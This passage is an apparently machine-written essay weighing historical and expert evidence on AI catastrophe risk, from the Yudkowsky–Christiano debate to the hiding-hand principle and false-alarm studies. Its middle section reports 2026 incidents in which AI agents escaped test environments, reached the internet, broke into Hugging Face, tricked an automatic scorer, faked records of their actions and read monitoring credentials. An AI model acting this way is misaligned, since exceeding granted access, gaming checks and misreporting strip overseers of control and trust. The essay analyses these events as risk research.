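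Yudkowsky uses the history of neural networks to illustrate the value of retries. For decades most networks used a function called the sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with a much simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Yudkowsky thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple tricks like this one, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he thinks, they will make their first critical try with methods as flawed as the sigmoid.

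He also thinks developers are short of time. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, so the leader can't stay safe by building only weak systems. In his view, having only one try would be a grave danger by historical standards even with unlimited time, as would having a deadline even with unlimited tries, and people face both limits at once.

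Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He expects AI to improve gradually under continuous training, without a sudden leap from harmless to overwhelming. An AI that hid its abilities while waiting for a chance to rebel would do badly in this process, because training favors systems that do impressive things. He also expects that before any AI can build the exotic weapons Yudkowsky describes, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive.

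Yudkowsky worries that deception will hide later problems. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, people die anyway, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the other problems. His argument is sound as long as researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, but a method that only made deception harder to detect would also look like success.

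Christiano concedes that people usually settle technical disputes by having their failures "thrown in our face", but that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it's too late. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. He concludes that the lack of pressure makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically. On this account, people could have the chance to learn from their mistakes and still not take it.

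The two had seen long before that their dispute might not be settled in time. In an exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) was told that the difficulty of these problems was an empirical question. He was nervous about whether anyone could test it "before the mission-critical stage".

### Failures that nobody sees

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if people can see problems and keep fixing them. AI therefore kills everyone mostly in worlds where this process fails, and he asks how it could fail without a sudden leap in AI ability or a scheming AI.

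Mistakes can go uncorrected when people are rewarded for hiding them. For example, a software executive might pay developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. If the developers just stop displaying the messages, the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings works the same way. It fixes some problems but also selects for whatever the raters overlook, so the remaining problems are harder to see.

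Another problem is not knowing what to ask. Someone gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, tests it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have told them if they had asked, but testing the generator would not have led them to ask.

An AI adviser might not help even if it raised the question. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy mix an odd powder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the mixing is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little to judge between them, and to test the powder he would have to mix explosives in his own yard.

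Wentworth's last case is a goal that trial and error can't reach. A campaigner can test which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but nobody can test in the same way how to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because there is no quick result to check. Wentworth took this example from Christiano, so even Christiano, the more hopeful of the two, doesn't expect experiments to settle everything.

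Someone can agree with everything Wentworth says and still hold a low estimate, because the argument shows where the danger lies without showing how large it is. Suppose correction works in 90% of possible futures, which have a 2% chance of catastrophe, and fails in the other 10%, which have a 60% chance. The total chance is 7.8%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the futures where correction fails. One reader also objected that correction doesn't simply work or fail, since feedback can be faster or slower, and researchers can often restate a problem so that they can experiment on it.

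### Whether safety measures only postpone the fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe an odder argument, that correcting small mistakes makes things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death.

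Their argument about AI has the same shape. It assumes that:

- a safety failure is certain to happen at some point, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result;
- safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of that first failure.

If all three are true, and people shouldn't do what they expect will make things worse, then they shouldn't adopt the measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

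The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI fails early, with a 5% chance that the failure is catastrophic, and that with the measure it fails later, with a 20% chance. If failure is certain, the measure raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 20%. But if the measure also has an 80% chance of preventing the failure, the risk with the measure is only 4%. In this example, the measure lowers the risk as long as it prevents more than 75% of failures.

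Cappelen and colleagues doubt that prevention can stay that good. If a late failure were certain to be catastrophic, the measure in the example would have to prevent 95% of failures to break even. They point out that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that safety, unlike damage, requires precision. Even if AI strengthened defense as much as attack, the balance would fluctuate, and one moment when attack had the advantage could be enough. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make one certain.

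*AI Safety* also considers the reply that people learn from falling, and answers that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. But then the argument requires every climb to end in an early fall. A small AI failure today doesn't prevent a catastrophe in ten years unless people respond by climbing more carefully or not at all. If they do, they have learned from the failure, as the reply says they can. Otherwise the early failure has only postponed the larger one. The person who posted the paper on the forum LessWrong added that Yudkowsky mainly argues for stopping the building of such systems, whereas chalk helps the climber continue.

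A useful warning remains about repairs that remove only the symptoms and let development continue. AI companies had several small failures in 2026, and how they responded is some evidence of whether to expect repairs of this kind.

### The incidents of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face began in May, when OpenAI was training agents on some tasks that couldn't be done because they depended on files the agents couldn't reach. According to the company's August technical report, the agents looked for other routes. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they began leaving one another notes in a shared software service, and by May 26 some had used that service to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

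On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents that were using the notes and moving through the network, and decided that the test could continue. By then, agents had gained administrator control of the service, and their activity caused it to break down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The next day, agents set up a new message board and got onto the internet again by a different route.

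Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It found stolen Hugging Face credentials only after another alarm, about its internal systems, on July 19. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that they had already been cancelled. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and eight weeks since OpenAI's staff had first seen the warning signs.

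The damage was modest. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, The Record reported. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Schneier compared the attack to the Morris Worm, another experiment that escaped the lab, and asked why nobody was bringing charges.

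Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. They report on the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents already had a way to generate the answers to their tasks, and were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that it wouldn't catch them. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others.

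More than 7% of the transcripts contained a faked record of what an agent had done. The fakes the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, and agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra says that the team discovered the tampering on its second-to-last day. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, and lists five things she got badly wrong. She estimates that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorized operation running inside an AI company, and that there may not be another warning this clear.

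"More than half of the way" is only an impression, and her forecast covers only the first step toward a takeover. Her point about hiding is better supported. These agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and the same tricks would also affect the records people read.

This episode partly fits Wentworth's account of hidden failures. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, so the process that was supposed to improve them had strengthened the fault. But the fault wasn't hidden, since OpenAI's tools and staff detected it in May and June. The company admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and Christiano's worry about institutions better describes that missed chance.

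In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's cases went back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency, and the company disclosed them on July 30, so at least some took about three months to become public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its records and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

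Optimists can fairly say that people corrected every known failure. OpenAI also found that, in the same kind of test, the attacking models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with an ordinary precaution, the instructions and software that surround its public products.

But correction works only if people notice a failure and stop it before it becomes irreversible. Nine days was fast enough for agents trying to raise a test score, but it would be too slow for a system that needed two days to copy itself beyond anyone's reach. On July 19 OpenAI's agents also read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool, so a more hostile system might have delayed its detection.

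It is also unclear whether the repairs address the cause. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, and that its safeguards and planned remedies were outside their scope. METR has since called for independent investigations that would examine, among other things, whether a developer's remedies address the root cause of the misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this.

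### Pauses, and how long they lasted

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. OpenAI stopped all work with the model mainly responsible for the break-in on July 25. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

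On September 12, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

About a week later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company suspended training of its most capable models. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. This was a real change from June, when staff let a test continue after an alarm.

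During the 11-day suspension, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes new offline training environments. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

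Other decisions went the opposite way. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

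How much unexpected slowdowns help depends on their size as well as their number. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, roughly as several recent estimates suggest, a complete halt of 25 days would delay progress by about a fifth of one doubling. The actual pauses covered only part of one company's work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra between them, and Anthropic released a new model during the second.

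The acceleration has been larger and has lasted longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, but at 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Neither group has recorded a lasting slowdown. A short pause can still be worth more than its length suggests if it comes just before a dangerous step, and the September pause uncovered flaws that agents could have used.

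### How forecasters have misjudged the pace

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of prediction, made several forecasts about AI, including the chance that it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the institute's 2025 follow-up on accuracy, specialists had put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

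The institute's newer expert panel seems to be making the same mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These experts' median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Their definition is demanding, since the AI has to outdo nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

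The forecasting site Metaculus is a partial exception. Early in 2025, its users' median date for the first general AI system was about 2031. By July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, even though AI had made rapid progress in between. This can happen because AI can improve quickly at mathematics while remaining poor at something else that the definition requires, which on Metaculus includes assembling a model car. So forecasters have clearly underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but the record doesn't establish that they are underestimating how soon systems that could cause a catastrophe will arrive.

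An error about pace also matters more in one direction than the other, and the direction depends on a person's original forecast. Suppose safety research needs ten more years. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 15 years thinks there are five years to spare. If it comes seven years early, the research will be two years short, while a seven-year delay only adds to the margin. Someone who expects dangerous AI in five years already thinks the research will come too late. For them an earlier arrival changes little, but a seven-year delay would give the research time to finish, which could prevent a catastrophe.

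## Unforeseen harms and benefits of earlier technologies

AI has been producing surprises for only a few years, and none has ended in catastrophe. Earlier technologies have a longer record, so people can compare what planners expected with what happened decades later. In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, the sociologist Robert Merton explained why the two often differ.

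Merton gave five reasons why actions have unforeseen effects. People don't know enough, and learning more takes time and energy they need for other things. They make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want a result so badly that they ignore its later effects, or feel bound by their values to act whatever the effects. Finally, a public prediction can change the behavior it describes. For example, Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organize, which helped prevent that outcome. A warning of AI catastrophe could also help prevent it, and a forecaster who ignores that possibility will overestimate the risk.

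Merton also pointed out that unforeseen consequences need not be unwelcome. Most of his reasons why people fail to foresee consequences apply equally to good and bad ones, although someone eager for a result has more motive to overlook the bad ones.

### The hiding hand

In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that good surprises often make up for bad ones. One of his examples was a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in what was then East Pakistan. The mill got about 85% of its raw material from nearby bamboo forests. In its seventh year the bamboo flowered, as it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The mill imported pulp for a while, organized the collection of bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, and began testing other fast-growing plants. Hirschman thought that planners who had foreseen such trouble would probably never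 have started the project.

Hirschman drew a general principle from such cases. People can't count on being creative, so they underestimate how well they will solve problems. They take on hard projects only because they underestimate the difficulties by about as much. He called whatever conceals the difficulties the *hiding hand*.

Unforeseen problems also have to appear late enough that people solve them instead of abandoning the project. Colonial administrators in East Africa started a groundnut scheme and a hydroelectric station at Owen Falls in Uganda at about the same time, and both soon ran into financial difficulty. They gave up the groundnut scheme after a few years. By the time the power station's problems were clear, they had spent too much on it to abandon it, so they built transmission lines and found new customers in Kenya and in smaller Ugandan towns.

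Hirschman's principle gives optimists a reason to expect solutions that nobody can foresee. But the rescuers in his examples had years to find them, and kept looking partly because they were too committed to stop. An AI company that has spent billions on a model is committed in the same way, even when stopping would be safer. Hirschman wrote that people need some luck to come out well. He added that when they overestimate the benefits as well as underestimate the costs, the results have included bankruptcies and "lost or ruinously won wars".

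### Two thousand projects

Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested his principle on 2,062 dams, railways, roads and other large projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They compared construction costs with the estimates made when the decision to build was taken. To measure benefits, they compared use in the first year, such as the number of train passengers, with the forecast. If Hirschman was right, benefits should have exceeded forecasts by more than costs exceeded estimates. Instead, costs were on average 39% higher than estimated and use was 10% lower than forecast.

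Only 327 of the projects had figures for both costs and benefits. In 22% of these, benefits exceeded forecasts by more than costs did, which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call the benevolent hiding hand. They call the pattern in the other 78% the malevolent hiding hand. Planners also didn't seem to learn from experience, since cost overruns showed no significant trend over more than 80 years.

The 78% overstates how many projects were disappointing. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost $100 million and bring $300 million in benefits, but it costs $150 million and brings $360 million. Its net benefit is $210 million, more than the $200 million expected. The test would still count it as malevolent, because costs exceeded the forecast by 50% and benefits by only 20%.

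Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, responded to *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg's own report of the test. He argued that the test leaves out benefits over a project's whole life, unintended effects and the problem-solving that interested Hirschman most. In Ika's sample of 161 World Bank projects, the hiding hand was more common than its opposite. Lepenies (2018) thought qualitative work like Hirschman's should not be judged by large-sample statistics at all.

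Flyvbjerg (2018) replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that Ika had used supervisors' memories of their own projects. The supervisors rated performance from 1 to 7, and Ika counted 4 and above as success, so random answers would have produced a 57% success rate. Flyvbjerg also cited a review of transport projects, which found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20% and rarely justify a project that isn't otherwise worth building. He added that several of the projects Hirschman counted as successes failed soon after Hirschman finished his study, and even Ika calls the Karnaphuli mill "a disastrous development failure".

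A later study supports Ika with better data. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (2023), compared the economic value of 43 dams as estimated before construction and after completion. The three tests gave these results:

| Test | Projects | What it measured | Benevolent | Malevolent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
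| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 | Construction cost and first-year use | 22% | 78% |
| Ika | 161 | Supervisors' ratings | about 12% | 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 | Costs and economic benefits | 33% | 21% |

The figures for Ika come from Flyvbjerg's reply. In the last two tests, many projects fitted neither description. The dam results also show how much the size of a surprise matters. Benevolent cases outnumbered malevolent ones by less than two to one, but the benevolent cases gained $11.3 billion while the malevolent ones lost $2.3 billion. However, the sample is small and leaves out dams built for several purposes, whose benefits are harder to calculate.

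Flyvbjerg and Sunstein have the strongest evidence that projects cost more than their planners say. That is a good reason to distrust a plan's promoters, who may be too hopeful or may exaggerate to get funding, but a weaker reason to distrust estimates by people who aren't promoting anything. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein themselves mention studies of US regulation that found errors in both directions but no systematic bias. Some regulations cost less than expected because companies invented cheaper ways to comply.

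The evidence therefore gives some support to pessimists who doubt a developer's safety plan. But it gives independent forecasters a reason to raise their estimates of AI catastrophe only if they had taken such a plan at face value.

### Warnings that came true, and warnings that didn't

Some people had warned of many harms that later surprised the public. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines 14 hazards, most of which people were slow to act on. Doctors reported the first injuries from radiation in 1896, and a credible warning about asbestos followed in 1898.

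For its first volume, the European Environment Agency chose cases in which warnings proved right, so those cases can't show how often warnings are wrong. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency took up the question again in a second volume in 2013.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for that volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In only four had a government acted against a danger that almost certainly didn't exist. One of these was the US response to swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people. The epidemic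 never came, but the vaccination campaign caused some deaths.

Hansen and Tickner's count does not show that 84 of 88 fears were justified, because it left out alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have not supported. They also called an alarm false only if there was at least "high confidence" that there was no harm, but could count a risk as real even if it was much smaller than people had feared. For example, they counted acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US government assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected.

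The sociologist Allan Mazur used a more balanced list of 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution rather than from a government official or campaign group, and if other health scares weren't already in the news. The amount of press coverage made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT met neither of the first two conditions, so Mazur's rules are only rough guides. Hansen and Tickner also used his book as a source, so the two studies partly overlap.

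By Mazur's count, 18 of 31 controversial warnings pointed to something real. But none of those 18 led to anything like extinction, so the proportion can't be used as the chance of an AI catastrophe. Such studies also can't count the harms that nobody warned about, which matter most for the catch-all.

According to PreventionWeb's summary of the 2013 volume, people now adopt new technologies faster and in more places at once, so a risk may spread before anyone understands it. This favors the pessimists, though five of the volume's cases show people benefiting from a quick response to an early warning.

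### A bomb, a refrigerant and a reassuring article

Individual cases can't settle how often surprises are harmful, but they can show how surprises happen.

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes the bomb far more powerful, and had treated the fuel's lithium-7 as nearly inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split the lithium-7, producing more tritium. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the crew later died.

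Yudkowsky's remark about rockets suggests that a designer's mistake rarely makes a device perform better. The Castle Bravo bomb test was an exception, since the designers' mistake made the bomb two and a half times as powerful as they intended. It was also a safety disaster, because the danger zone was based on the same calculation. Another bomb in the series, tested five weeks later, was expected to yield 1 megaton but produced about a tenth of that. Of the two errors, only the underestimate put people in danger. An AI system far more capable than its developers predicted could defeat their precautions in the same way.

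Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) caused harm much more slowly. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they hardly reacted with anything. Because they were so unreactive, they also lasted long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, over 40 years after CFCs were developed. The original safety tests had been accurate, but nobody had thought to consider effects on the upper atmosphere.

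Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that action since then has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. Optimists can fairly cite this as a case where people corrected a harm they had not foreseen. However, the Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that luck had played a part, because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought that if industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared in the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

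Reassuring predictions can also be wrong. In May 1940, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" in *Scientific American* reported experiments suggesting that a chain reaction in uranium would die out, and told readers not to lose sleep over atomic weapons. Two months earlier, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had secretly advised the British government that a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the element, could make a bomb. The article's case against an explosion in ordinary uranium was reasonable, but its readers had no way to know about the other route. The United States used a uranium bomb five years later.

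Other technologies had unforeseen benefits. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, an assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers now carry most of the world's long-distance data and correct people's eyesight. Chips designed for video game graphics turned out to be good for training neural networks. Most people would call this a benefit, but a pessimist about AI might count it as a harm because it brought powerful AI closer.

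### Good on average

On most accounts, technology has done far more good than harm. Around 1800, people lived about 30 years on average, and roughly four in ten children died before age five. Today average life expectancy is above 70, and fewer than one child in twenty dies that young. This supports the optimists' view, shared by Cowen, that a major new technology will probably leave people better off.

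Technology's excellent overall record doesn't mean that its surprises were good, because vaccines and fertilizers did much of their good by doing what people designed them to do. A technology that brings ten units of planned benefit and three units of unforeseen harm is well worth having, even though its surprises were bad. The projects in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's study may often have been like this. Steele and Stefánsson could therefore be right that the unforeseen effects were mostly disruptive, but nobody has measured those effects as a whole.

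Average welfare is also the wrong measure for catastrophe, which depends on the worst surprise. Suppose each major invention has a 99% chance of making life better and a 1% chance of killing everyone. People would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred inventions, and if they did, every one of those inventions would have made life better.

Taken at face value, that record would rule out a high average risk. If each invention had a 3% chance of causing extinction, humanity would survive a hundred of them only 5% of the time. But most of those inventions, such as the plow or the printing press, had no obvious way to kill everyone, so surviving them is almost no evidence about the risk from technologies that could. If only three of the hundred could have killed everyone, and each had a 20% chance of doing so, humanity would still have survived all three 51% of the time.

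### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

The historical record is also limited to technologies that humanity survived. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and calculated that it couldn't. They were right, but the designers of Castle Bravo were wrong about how the lithium in their bomb would react. If the physicists had been wrong about the atmosphere instead, nobody would be alive to record the mistake.

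Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has not gone extinct, whether the risk was high or low. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence an *anthropic shadow*. On this view, humanity's survival through a hundred inventions is no evidence that they were safe.

Others object that survival is still informative. Suppose someone thinks, before the hundred inventions, that it is equally likely that all of them carry a 1% risk of extinction or that none do. Humanity has a 37% chance of surviving the inventions if they are risky and is certain to survive them if they are safe. If this person then updates on survival in the ordinary way, they will be 73% confident that the inventions were safe (1 / 1.37). The objection depends on whether people may treat their own existence like any other evidence, which philosophers haven't settled. Either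 way, the record is too weak to rule out a 1% risk per invention.

The anthropic shadow applies only to outcomes that leave nobody to look back. If an earlier technology had permanently taken control from humanity, people could still study history and learn of it. No technology has done that, so the historical record is somewhat better evidence against permanent loss of control to AI than against extinction, though few earlier technologies could have taken control of anything.

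Survivors can also study near misses. If CFCs could have been much more destructive with a different element in them, people were closer to disaster than the outcome suggests. Near misses are more useful as evidence about dangers that vary in severity, such as chemical pollution, than about dangers that cause no trouble until they are overwhelming. Yudkowsky expects some of the worst AI failures to be of the second kind.

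### Inventions or successors

A *reference class* is the group of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. The base rate can vary greatly with the choice of class. In Alexander's two records, about a hundred inventions caused no extinction, while about a dozen successor species each replaced their predecessor.

A simple way to turn such counts into probabilities is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which adds one to the number of times something happened and two to the number of cases. It gives 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for successors. Someone unsure which class fits can take a weighted average:

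| Chance that AI is like a successor species | Resulting estimate of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47% |

Nearly all the disagreement between people who use this table comes from the first column rather than the two base rates, so they have to argue about what AI will be like.

A historical comparison is most useful when the cause of the past outcome is also present in the new case. People have survived their inventions largely because they decided what to use them for and could usually repair, restrict or abandon them. None of these inventions had plans of its own. Intelligent species may have replaced their predecessors because they wanted the same land and food, multiplied quickly and were better at getting what they needed. People who expect AI to remain under its users' control therefore have good reason to compare it with earlier inventions, while those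 who expect AI systems to pursue their own aims, copy themselves and outcompete people have good reason to compare them with intelligent species that replaced their predecessors.

Neither comparison fits well. Developers can design AI, test it on tasks and train it on human writing, but nobody did any of this with *Homo sapiens*. Many people alive today also have some Neanderthal ancestors, so replacement wasn't always complete. AI differs from tools like the plow and the printing press too, because OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 to break into another company. OpenAI was then able to stop them, as it could with a faulty product. The incident is a reason to give the successor class some weight, but not most of the weight.

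A pattern that has held in every case also deserves caution when there are only a few cases. One reason officials acted so quickly on swine flu in 1976 was that every previous new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic. There had been only a few such strains, and the 1976 strain disappeared without causing one. A dozen extinct species is a similarly small sample, and so is a hundred inventions if only a few of them could have killed everyone. In either case, evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people can control them should count for more than the base rate.
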